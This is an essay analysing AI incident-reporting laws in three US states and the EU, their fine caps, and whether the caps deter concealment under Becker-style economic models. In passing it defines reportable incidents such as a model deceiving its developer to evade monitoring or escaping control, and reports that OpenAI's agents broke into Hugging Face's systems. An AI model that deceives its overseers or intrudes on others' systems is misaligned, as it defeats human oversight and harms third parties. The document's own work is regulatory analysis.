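# Are the Penalties for Failing to Report AI Incidents Large Enough to Deter?

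## The reporting duties and the maximum fines

An incident reporting law requires a company to tell a public authority when something has gone seriously wrong with its product. Airlines, drug makers and nuclear plant operators have worked under such laws for decades, but AI developers are newer to them. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) that December, and Illinois followed with Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) in July 2026. A developer that has had an incident can report it and face possible scrutiny, lawsuits and bad press, or stay silent and risk a fine. Whether the fines give it enough reason to report depends first on what the statutes require and on the largest fine a court or regulator can impose.

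A firm commits a *reporting failure* when it files no report, or files one that is late, incomplete or false. The *penalty cap* is the most a court or regulator may impose for one violation. The three states set the cap in dollars. The EU sets a *revenue-based fine*, whose maximum is a percentage of the firm's annual turnover.

### Who must report and who pays

Because the three state laws share most of their wording, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats them as a de facto national standard. The laws apply to a *frontier developer*, a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. A company whose annual revenue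 first passes $500 million in March therefore does not count as large until the following January.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents but sets civil penalties only for large developers. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the 2026 bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, makes the same distinction, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). A young laboratory with plenty of investors' money, a very large model and few customers would break the law by hiding an incident but owe no civil penalty under these statutes. California's legislators wrote in the Act's findings that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. But a company that has trained a model of this size is hardly behind the frontier, and having few paying users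 doesn't make its model safer.

### What counts as an incident

All three states define a *critical safety incident* as any of four events:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
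4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

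So most reportable events involve harm that has already happened. Under the first heading, stealing the weights of even the most capable model is reportable only if somebody gets hurt. Only the fourth heading covers near misses, and a developer's lawyers could still dispute what the evaluation was designed to elicit and whether the increase in risk was material. SB 53 did not cover the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, as Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). Oddly, the bill's whistleblower provisions use a wider definition than its reporting duty, one that includes weight theft that damages property.

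The RAISE Act as first signed went further. According to a summary in the National Law Review, reportable incidents included the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorized use of a frontier model. These events had to be reported even if they caused no injury, as long as they pointed to an increased risk of critical harm.

### How fast, and to whom

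A developer in California has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. In New York the limit is 72 hours, and the report goes to a new office within the Department of Financial Services called DIGIT, short for the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois also allows 72 hours and requires the developer to notify both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

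The reporting periods also start at different points. California's starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that is still investigating can argue that it has not yet discovered one. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start once the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which leaves much less room for a long internal investigation. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require the developer to notify the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. In New York, a developer that gives this notice must still file the 72-hour report (Infobae, *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas*, 2026).

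The short report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and, in all three states, whether the incident arose from the developer's internal use of the model. The reports are exempt from state public-records laws, though officials may share them with other parts of government. If a state has designated a federal reporting standard as equivalent, a developer may satisfy the duty by following that standard, and failing to meet it then counts as a violation of the state law.

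Illinois' 72-hour duty to report incidents starts on January 1, 2027. Section 15 of the enrolled statute, which covers incident reports, has no date of its own, so it takes effect with the Act as a whole. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* both give January 1, 2027 for the Act. Illinois' default rule leads to the same date. A bill that the legislature passes before June 1 without naming an effective date takes effect the next January 1, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records this one as enrolled on May 29. Davis Wright Tremaine listed the 72-hour duty among obligations that begin on January 1, 2028, but that date appears in section 10, which governs the safety framework and the independent audit. The fine for a missed incident report has no later date, so it takes effect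 at the same time as the duty.

### The state fines and who can seek them

California caps fines at $1 million per violation, even for repeat offenders. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, so a court may impose a much smaller fine.

None of the statutes specifies how to count violations when a developer fails to report an incident for months. New York and Illinois charge large developers $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement, a form of registration, but neither state applies a daily charge to a missed incident report. The natural reading is therefore that concealing one incident counts as one violation in each state. On that reading, a developer that concealed an incident from all three states would owe at most $3 million the first time and $7 million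 if it did so again.

The same caps cover conduct besides silence. A large frontier developer risks the penalty if it

- fails to publish or transmit a document that the law requires,
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, its management of that risk or its compliance with its own framework (unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith),
- or breaches its frontier AI framework, the safety plan that it must write and publish.

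Starting in 2028, Illinois also penalizes developers that skip the annual independent audit. The framework clause affects reporting too, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. A developer that promised in its framework to disclose near misses could be fined for breaking that promise, even where the statute required no report. The possible fine gives developers some reason to keep such promises, but also a reason to promise little.

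Only the attorney general of each state can go to court for these penalties. In New York, a unit for AI enforcement that Attorney General Letitia James announced on November 17, 2026 will lead the work, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The New York and Illinois statutes expressly rule out a private right of action, meaning a right for an injured person or a competitor to sue over the violation itself. SB 53 has no such clause, but it reserves the penalty to the Attorney General and gives private parties no claim over a missed report. (It does let employees sue over retaliation.)

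Each of the three acts leaves existing rights and remedies under other laws in place. In its November 2026 suit against OpenAI, for instance, California alleges public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

### The European Union's two duties

The EU AI Act contains two reporting duties, enforced by different penalty provisions. Article 55 covers providers of *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, regardless of the provider's revenue. The provider must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, and where appropriate to national authorities.

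The Act gives no number of days for this duty. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, sets deadlines for companies that sign it: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. These categories are far wider than the American ones, since serious harm to one person's health can be enough and nobody has to show a risk to fifty people.

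Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has had this power since August 2, 2026. A provider that put a model on the market before August 2, 2025 has until August 2, 2027 to make that model comply.

Article 73 covers *high-risk systems*, such as AI that screens job applicants or helps run critical infrastructure. The provider must report an incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred. It must do so as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

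Article 99(4) sets a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover for breaching the provisions it lists, but Article 73, which requires providers to report serious incidents, is not among them. Article 16 is on the list. It requires a provider to run a quality management system that complies with Article 17, and Article 17 requires that system to include procedures for reporting serious incidents under Article 73. An authority could therefore fine a provider that had no reporting procedure, or had one it never put into practice. It would have a harder case against a provider that had sound procedures but failed to report one incident.

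A provider that fails to make an Article 73 report could still be penalised in two ways. Article 16 also covers Article 20, which requires a provider to inform the authorities immediately when it learns that its system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, as many serious incidents would. Article 99(1) also leaves member states to write their own penalty rules for infringements of the Act, so a national law may punish a missed Article 73 report directly, with whatever cap that country chose. The company using the system is more exposed than its maker, because its duty to pass on news of a serious incident falls under Article 26, which is on the list.

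The high-risk provisions have no practical force yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties until December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who must report | To whom, and how fast | Maximum fine for a missed report |
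|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | **In force** since January 1, 2026 | Every frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days | $1 million per violation, large frontier developers only |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | **In force**: duty since August 2, 2025, fines since August 2, 2026 | Every provider of such a model | AI Office, without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
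| New York RAISE Act | **Starts** January 1, 2027 | Every frontier developer | DIGIT, 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, large frontier developers only |
| Illinois SB 315 | **Starts** January 1, 2027 (framework and audit January 1, 2028) | Every frontier developer | Emergency management agency and attorney general, 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, large frontier developers only |
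| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | **Starts** December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 | Every provider of such a system | National market surveillance authority, 15 days at most | 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher, but only indirectly; national law may add its own |

### How the state caps came down

Legislators in both California and New York first proposed larger penalties. California's first attempt, SB 1047 of 2024, would have capped its heaviest penalties at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for repeat violations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, then introduced the narrower SB 53. An earlier draft of SB 53 allowed fines of up to $10 million for the most serious violations, but the enacted version caps them at $1 million.

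Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. In their findings, the legislators refer to "targeted interventions" that balance the technology's benefits against its risks, but they do not discuss the size of the fine.

New York's cut is better documented. The legislature passed the RAISE Act with fines capped at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that these caps were later cut to $1 million and $3 million. The cut came after Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The replacement, which she signed on March 27, 2026, repealed the original before it took effect. Some summaries still mix the two versions. For example, *Illinois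 Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, attributes to New York a threshold of 100 casualties and a minimum of $100 million in computing costs, neither of which is in the amended text.

Hochul objected in her signing memorandum that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity," as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That objection concerns scope and drafting, and does not explain a tenfold cut in the fines. Her argument for building "a unified benchmark" with California, quoted in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), comes closer to explaining the cut, since California's cap was already $1 million.

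According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), the lawmakers negotiating with Hochul thought her proposal weakened the bill too much to accept, and talks stalled for a time. They won back faster reporting. Hochul had proposed California's 15-day limit and a duty that began only once an incident had definitely occurred, but the final text has a 72-hour limit and a duty that begins once there is reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Illinois later adopted the 72-hour limit and New York's reduced fines.

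## How large a fine must be to make reporting the cheaper choice

Economists have a standard method for working out whether $1 million is enough to make a company report, a question that lawmakers' reasons for the state caps don't settle. The method gives a definite answer once we know the probability that the state will punish a failure to report and the amount the company would lose by reporting.

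### Becker's model and the expected penalty

The economist Gary Becker set out this method in *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted 1974). He assumed that a person commits an offense when he expects to gain more from it than from spending his time and money on something else. In his account, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. He meant the theory to cover tax evasion and other white-collar offenses as well as robbery. It probably suits companies better than robbers, since companies employ people to make this kind of calculation.

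The *odds of sanction*, *p*, are the probability that the law covers the conduct and that the authorities discover it, pursue it and punish it. If an offense brings in *Y* and the fine is *f*, the offender ends up with *Y − f* when punished and *Y* otherwise, or *Y − pf* on average. The amount *pf* is the *expected penalty*. A $3 million fine that offenders pay one time in three has an expected penalty of $1 million, and so does a $10 million fine that they pay one time in ten. Someone who cares only about averages will treat the two as equal.

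Becker concluded from this that if offenders care only about the average penalty, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and fine those few enormously. Catching people costs the state money for police, judges and juries, whereas a fine only moves money from one party to another. He thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh punishments with low odds of capture.

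A penalty cap rules that policy out. Once a legislature caps fines at $1 million, the state can raise the expected penalty only by catching more offenders, and never above $1 million.

### A fine that matches the harm

With Becker's formula a legislature can work out what penalty offenders expect, but it still needs a target. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell have a rule for this: the fine should equal the harm divided by the odds of sanction, or *h/p*. (Their full version adds the state's own cost of imposing the fine.)

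Suppose a company could spend $4 million on a precaution that would prevent $10 million of damage to other people, and the state punishes one such case in three. If the fine is $10 million, the company expects to pay about $3.3 million, so it skips the precaution. If the fine is $30 million, the company expects to pay $10 million, equal to the damage, so it takes the precaution. A company whose precaution would cost $12 million would still skip it, which is the right outcome under this rule because the precaution costs more than the damage it would prevent.

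The fines in the state AI laws are far smaller than this rule requires. If the chance of being fined is one in three, the rule calls for a fine of over $3 billion for $1 billion of property damage, the threshold for a "catastrophic risk". At the same odds, a $1 million fine matches a harm of about $333,000. Legislators can't have meant the fine for a missed report to make developers pay for the damage their models do, which other laws cover.

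### Preventing incidents and reporting them

A government might want developers to have fewer incidents, and it might also want to hear about the ones they have. A reporting penalty directly serves the second aim. A developer that has a terrible incident and reports it on time owes no reporting penalty, and neither does a developer that has no incidents.

The state therefore has to base the fine for not reporting on what the firm saves by keeping quiet, rather than on the size of the harm, as it would for a fine meant to prevent the harm. A small incident that would badly embarrass a company may need a larger fine than a serious one that customers would care little about.

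### The reporting condition

Let *D*, the *cost of disclosure*, be everything the firm loses when the incident becomes known, such as customers, legal costs and executives' time. A firm that reports is certain to lose *D*.

A firm that stays silent may pay nothing. But with probability *p* the authorities punish it, and then it pays *D* after all, because the incident is now known, plus the fine *F*, plus the *concealment loss* *R*, meaning the extra damage a firm suffers when people learn that it hid something. On average, silence costs *p(D + F + R)*. The firm reports when that is at least as much as reporting costs:

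*D ≤ p(D + F + R)*

Dividing both sides by *p* and then subtracting *D* gives the reporting condition:

*F + R ≥ D(1 − p)/p*

The fraction *(1 − p)/p* is the odds against punishment. If the state punishes one concealed incident in three, the odds are two to one, and *F + R* must be at least twice *D*, or $20 million for an incident that would cost the firm $10 million to disclose. If it punishes one in ten, the odds are nine to one, and *F + R* must be at least nine times *D*, or $90 million for the same incident.

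| Odds of sanction (*p*) | *F + R* needed when *D* is $10 million | Largest *D* for which a $1 million fine alone secures a report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $90 million | about $111,000 |
| 1 in 3 | $20 million | $500,000 |
| 1 in 2 | $10 million | $1 million |
| 9 in 10 | about $1.1 million | $9 million |
| 99 in 100 | about $101,000 | $99 million |

With no concealment loss and a one-in-three chance of detection, California's maximum fine makes reporting the cheaper choice only if *D* is below $500,000. That is a thousandth of the annual revenue threshold for a large developer. New York and Illinois allow a $3 million fine for a repeat violation, which raises the limit on *D* to $1.5 million.

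The fine can be much smaller when *p* is close to 1. A firm that is almost sure the state will catch it expects to lose *D* whether or not it reports, so silence saves it almost nothing, and a small additional fine makes reporting cheaper. A $1 million fine is enough to get a report of a $10 million incident if the probability of sanction is above about 91 percent.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models a similar condition for a company that holds personal data under India's data protection law. Complying costs the company 100 million rupees a year. If it doesn't comply, it faces a 15 percent chance of a 2.5 billion rupee fine and a further 1 billion rupees in lost reputation. Not complying therefore costs 525 million rupees on average, about five times the cost of complying, and any probability above about 3 percent would be enough to make complying cheaper. The figures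 are illustrative, but they show that when the fine is 25 times the cost of complying, the only remaining concern is whether the regulator has the staff to catch anyone. By contrast, a $1 million fine is only a tenth of the cost of a $10 million disclosure, which raises the threshold from 3 percent to 91 percent.

### Exposure without punishment, and confidential reports

The condition treats exposure and punishment as the same event, but an incident can become public without leading to a fine. The Hugging Face break-in became public, but SB 53 did not cover it, so the chance of a Californian fine was zero. If *q* is the chance that the incident becomes known by any route, including through journalists, victims or employees, and the concealment loss is zero, then silence costs *qD + pF*, and the fine has to reach *D(1 − q)/p*. With *D* at $10 million, *p* at one in ten and *q* at one in two,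 the required fine falls from $90 million to $50 million.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents, and 19 of them state no consequence for failing to report. Two Brazilian provisions carry a corrective order. India deliberately separated reporting from penalties in its national AI incident database. Where the fine, *F*, is zero, a firm reports only if the concealment loss exceeds what it saves by staying silent. That loss depends on how likely exposure is and how angry people would be.

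The other simplification is that *D* is the same whether the firm reports the incident or somebody else discovers it. A report that stays out of the public record, as reports do in all three states, should cost the firm less than public exposure. Suppose a confidential report costs $2 million and public exposure costs $10 million. If the chance of discovery is one in three, silence costs the firm $3.3 million on average even with no fine, so it reports. If the chance is one in ten, *F + R* has to reach $10 million, which is well below $90 million but still ten times the Californian cap.

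### What reporting does for prevention

The fine for silence also affects how hard a firm tries to avoid incidents. An incident costs the firm whichever is cheaper, reporting or staying silent. In the earlier $10 million case, suppose the firm has a one-in-ten chance of being caught and faces a $1 million fine and no concealment loss. It stays silent and expects to lose $1.1 million, so it has no reason to spend more than that on preventing the incident. If the fine plus the concealment loss (*F + R*) rises to $90 million, the firm reports and every incident costs it $10 million, so it has reason to spend about nine times as much on prevention. Raising *F + R* further to $200 million doesn't strengthen that incentive, because the firm already reports and never pays it.

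*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) contains a formal version of this idea, in a model of an AI vendor deciding how much effort to put into reducing risk. A reporting duty raises that effort by an amount proportional to *μρ*, where *ρ* is the probability that a reportable incident reaches the regulator in a form it can act on and *μ* measures how much trouble with the regulator follows. Because the two are multiplied, a duty that covers few incidents, or that regulators never follow up, adds very little effort. This is a result from a model, not a measurement.

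Requiring firms to report could backfire. *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) models firms that must report security breaches to the authorities and that divide their security budget between detection and prevention. In the model, the duty to report leads firms to spend too much on detection and too little on prevention, although some enforcement practices can shift spending back toward prevention. This worry seems weaker to me for AI than for ordinary computer security, because developers still know little about what their models do and more detection would be valuable in itself.

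### Rewarding the firm that comes forward

The standard treatment of self-reporting, *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994), extends Becker's model by letting an offender report himself and pay a sanction *r* for certain, instead of risking a larger sanction *s* with probability *p*. He reports if *r* is no more than *ps*. Substituting *D* for *r* and *D + F + R* for *s* gives the reporting condition above.

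Their main finding is that the state can set *r* equal to *ps* and get firms to report without weakening deterrence. Imagine 300 firms, 60 of which have broken a rule. The state examines 100 firms, finds about 20 violators and fines each one $9 million, collecting $180 million. Now it offers a $3 million sanction to any firm that confesses. Breaking the rule still costs a firm $3 million on average, so the same 60 firms break it. All 60 confess, and the state again collects $180 million. If it examines a third of the 240 silent firms, as before, it does 80 examinations instead of 100, and it learns of 60 violations instead of about 20.

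The state must keep examining firms, or the threat of punishment disappears. Kaplow and Shavell also allowed for examiners who make mistakes. In their model, every firm the state punishes for silence is innocent, because every guilty firm has already confessed. That ought to worry anyone enforcing a definition as open to dispute as "materially increased" catastrophic risk.

Under the AI laws, most of *r*, the cost of reporting, depends on how customers, journalists and plaintiffs react to a disclosure. The state can reduce it only slightly, for instance by keeping reports confidential or by treating the violations they reveal leniently. Leniency matters because a report may show that the developer broke its own safety framework, which carries the same $1 million cap. If that full fine were certain to follow, reporting a $10 million incident would cost $11 million, and with a one-in-three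 chance of being caught, *F + R* would have to reach $22 million.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes safe harbors under which firms that find a violation through systematic auditing, disclose it promptly and fix it could receive a reduced penalty or immunity, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases. Under Kaplow and Shavell's formula, the discount should be *1 − p* of the full sanction, where *p* is the chance of being caught without confessing. A firm with a one in three chance of being caught should get two thirds off, and one with a one in ten chance should get nine tenths off. Kaplow and Shavell thought real discounts were often much too small. If the discount is larger than the formula gives, firms still report, but they pay less for an incident and so have less reason to prevent one.

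Many people don't report even when the law rewards it. Kaplow and Shavell suggested that, besides the small discounts for reporting, some offenders underestimate the penalty or don't realize they committed a violation, while others have good reason to think nobody will find out. The last reason is the most troubling in the case of AI developers. If a model breaks into another company's systems, the victim may complain, so *p* might be nine in ten, and a fine of $1.1 million would be enough if disclosure costs $10 million. If a model deceives its developers inside the laboratory, there is no outside witness. If *p* is then one in ten, the fine would have to be $90 million for the same disclosure. One cap on fines has to cover both cases, and it works worst for incidents the government has no other way to learn about.

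In *The economics of mandatory security breach reporting to authorities*, Laube and Böhme (2016) modeled regulators whose audits can't distinguish a firm that hid a breach from one that never noticed it. They found that even under optimistic assumptions about how much the reports help, it may be hard to set a sanction at which the law does more good than harm. In some models, higher fines even reduce the number of reports.

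### Where real firms depart from the model

The calculations so far assume that the firm cares only about average cost, but Becker's formula also allows for other attitudes to risk. An offender who dislikes risk responds more to a percentage rise in the fine than to the same percentage rise in the odds of being caught, while one who enjoys risk responds more to the odds. Suppose disclosure costs $10 million, *F + R* is $60 million and the odds of being caught are one in ten. Silence costs $7 million on average, so a firm that is neutral about risk keeps quiet. A firm that would pay $11 million to avoid a one-in-ten chance of losing $70 million reports. Kaplow and Shavell's result still holds when firms dislike risk, and self-reporting has the further advantage of removing the risk for firms that confess. But a company with revenue above $500 million is unlikely to worry much about a $1 million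 fine. If fear of risk leads such a company to report, it will be because of what customers and courts might do.

The size of the fine also matters less to the managers who decide whether to report. A manager who would lose a bonus or a job when the incident comes out, and who pays no part of the company's fine, has a reason to hide the incident however large *F* is. Some laws address this by threatening the individual. Kaplow and Shavell point to the American statute on hazardous substances, under which failing to report a release can mean prison, and to hit-and-run laws for drivers. They argue that threatening prison for silence takes few resources, because people who report never serve the sentence. The three state AI laws instead impose civil penalties on the developer for a missed report. Differences between employees' interests and the company's can also encourage reporting, since an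 engineer who bears none of the company's disclosure cost may be quite willing to speak up, and the Californian law lets employees sue over retaliation.

The condition leaves out the value of delay. If a firm discounts future losses at 10 percent a year and expects punishment to take three years to arrive, then *F + R* in the $10 million example has to reach about $30 million at odds of one in three, instead of $20 million. At one in ten, it has to reach about $123 million. A firm that is about to raise money or launch a product may value even a few months' delay far more than this, because disclosure would cost it more then. On the natural reading of the state laws, hiding an incident for three years carries the same maximum fine as hiding it for three weeks.

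Once the deadline has passed, the fine discourages reporting if the state always fines late reporters in full, because confessing then costs *D + F* for certain. If disclosure costs $10 million, the fine is $1 million and the chance of being caught is one in three, a firm will confess only if the concealment loss is at least $22 million. With a $3 million fine, the loss must be at least $26 million. An attorney general who wanted late reports would have to make it known that firms that report late will be fined much less than firms caught not reporting.

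A fine works only on a firm that can pay it. Kaplow and Shavell set the maximum sanction at the offender's wealth. The state fines are too small for that limit to matter to the companies that owe them, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports little evidence that the major AI developers are too poor to pay for the harm they cause. The limit could still matter if an incident were bad enough to threaten the company itself. For example, a firm worth $100 million might lose $80 million by disclosing an incident. No fine can take more than $100 million from it, so if the odds of being fined are one in three, silence costs it at most $33 million on average and it stays silent. The state could get that firm to report only by raising the odds to 80 percent.

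## What a developer gains by staying silent

Under the reporting condition, the more a company would lose by disclosing an incident, the larger the fine has to be. Staying silent spares the company that loss for as long as the secret holds. For a company that sells AI models, the loss has five main parts:

- A later release. The developer may have to postpone a model while it works out what went wrong.
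- Lost customers, especially businesses that trust a model with their own data and can switch to a rival's.
- Less money from investors, who may pay less for shares if they learn of an incident just before a stock-market listing or a funding round.
- An investigation, which takes up the time of lawyers, engineers and executives even if no penalty follows.
- Evidence for plaintiffs. The exemption from public-records laws doesn't by itself stop a court from ordering the developer to produce its report in a lawsuit.

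Because of that exemption, filing a report exposes a developer mainly to investigators and perhaps later to plaintiffs. Customers and investors hear nothing unless someone leaks the report or the state acts on it.

Evidence can be worth a great deal to plaintiffs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recorded a $1.5 billion cost in 2025 for settling *Bartz*, a class action by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, 2026). The case did not involve a safety incident, but the settlement was 1,500 times California's penalty cap.

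### Revenues and valuations

Until late 2026, comparisons between the fines and Anthropic's size relied on its *run rate*, a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) quotes the company's May 2026 figure of $47 billion. Anthropic then filed to sell shares to the public and had to state the revenue it had booked. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports revenue of $11.56 billion from April to June and $16.96 billion from July to September. The first quarter of the two equals about $46 billion a year, so the run rate was a fair guide at the time, but the second equals about $68 billion.

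US securities rules require an auditor to check the annual accounts in a prospectus, but not the later quarterly figures. Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.585 billion is therefore audited, while its 2026 quarterly figures are unaudited, though a false figure in the filing could expose the company to lawsuits. The audited accounts put its 2024 revenue at $386 million, so under the states' test, which uses the preceding year's revenue, Anthropic would not have counted as a large frontier developer at any time in 2025, even though its revenue grew about twelvefold that year.

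OpenAI is a private company and publishes no accounts. It told investors in November that its revenue had risen by roughly half in one quarter, to $10 billion, according to documents seen by the Wall Street Journal and described in Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*.

The valuations are less certain than the revenues. Anthropic's IPO price valued it at around $1.5 trillion, and the first trades on November 19, 2026 raised that to around $2 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. OpenAI's latest valuation, $1.25 trillion, comes from unnamed people quoted in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. OpenAI had first sought $30 billion or more at a $1.4 trillion valuation. CNBC's sources later put the amount raised at $15 billion,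 according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

Google and Meta earn far more, mostly from advertising. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of $127.58 billion from July to September, according to RTTNews' *Alphabet Q3 Profit Falls Despite 25% Revenue Growth; Cloud Revenue Doubles* (2026). Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called this an annual rate of half a trillion dollars, as quoted in Infobae's *Alphabet (Google) reduce un 25% el beneficio en el tercer trimestre* (2026). Meta's audited accounts for 2025 show revenue of about $200 billion. Both companies are publicly traded, so their market value changes daily.

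### The caps in minutes of revenue

Dividing the fines by these revenues gives a comparison that is common in commentary on the state laws.

| Developer | Revenue used | Kind of figure | Time to earn $1 million | Time to earn $3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $16.96 billion, July to September 2026 | Company's figure in a securities filing | 8 minutes | 23 minutes |
| OpenAI | About $10 billion, July to September 2026 | Company's figure, given to investors and seen by the press | 13 minutes | 40 minutes |
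| Alphabet | $127.58 billion, July to September 2026 | Company's published quarterly results | 1 minute | 3 minutes |
| Meta | About $200 billion in 2025 | Audited | Under 3 minutes | 8 minutes |
| A firm at the legal threshold | $500 million a year | Set by the statutes | 17.5 hours | 53 hours |

At its May run rate, Anthropic earned $1 million in about 11 minutes and $3 million in about 34 minutes. Based on its audited 2025 revenue, earning $1 million took nearly two hours. The $7 million that a developer might owe for hiding a second incident from all three states now equals about 55 minutes of Anthropic's revenue. For a firm at the threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

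These numbers don't show whether a company will report, even though they make the fines look absurdly small. Suppose one developer earns $500 million a year and another earns $68 billion. Each has an incident that would cost it $100,000 to disclose, mostly in legal fees. If it stays silent, it has a one-in-ten chance of being caught and having to pay a $1 million fine on top of the disclosure cost. Silence therefore costs either company $110,000 on average, so both report. If disclosure would cost each of them $10 million instead, both stay silent. The larger firm earns 136 times as much as the smaller one, but this doesn't affect either decision.

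Total revenue is an especially poor guide to what Alphabet gains by staying silent. Infobae puts its advertising revenue for the quarter at $82 billion, or 64 percent of the total, and an incident with an AI model might leave that business untouched. High revenue also doesn't mean a developer is making money. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter that it took in nearly $17 billion, and OpenAI reported an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Both could still easily pay a $1 million fine. Anthropic alone held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

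The comparison does matter when an incident puts a share of the company's revenue at risk. If customers react to an incident by withholding one day's spending, the firm at the threshold loses about $1.4 million and Anthropic loses about $184 million. If a $1 million fine is the only penalty and lost revenue counts in full as a loss, the smaller firm reports once the chance of being sanctioned exceeds 58 percent, while Anthropic reports only if it exceeds 99.5 percent. The main argument for setting fines as a percentage of turnover is that a developer's losses from this kind of incident grow with its sales, while a fixed cap does not.

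Some of what a developer gains by staying silent grows with the size of its business, including the customers it keeps, the release dates it meets and the share price it protects. The savings on lawyers' fees and report writing are mostly the same whether it has a hundred large customers or ten thousand.

### Customers and investors

Around 250 customers each brought Anthropic at least $10 million in the year to September, and more than 1,900 brought it at least $1 million, according to Financial Express. If one of those 250 left for a year because of an incident, Anthropic would lose sales worth at least ten times the Californian cap. It would probably lose more, because for every $100 that existing customers spent a year earlier, they were spending roughly $900 by September, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

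Public incidents don't always drive customers away. OpenAI's revenue grew by about half in the quarter that began in July 2026, the month its agents broke into Hugging Face. It had grown 18 percent in the previous quarter, according to ANI's *OpenAI continues to report heavy losses as revenue rises*. Some customers may have left, but not enough to show in total revenue.

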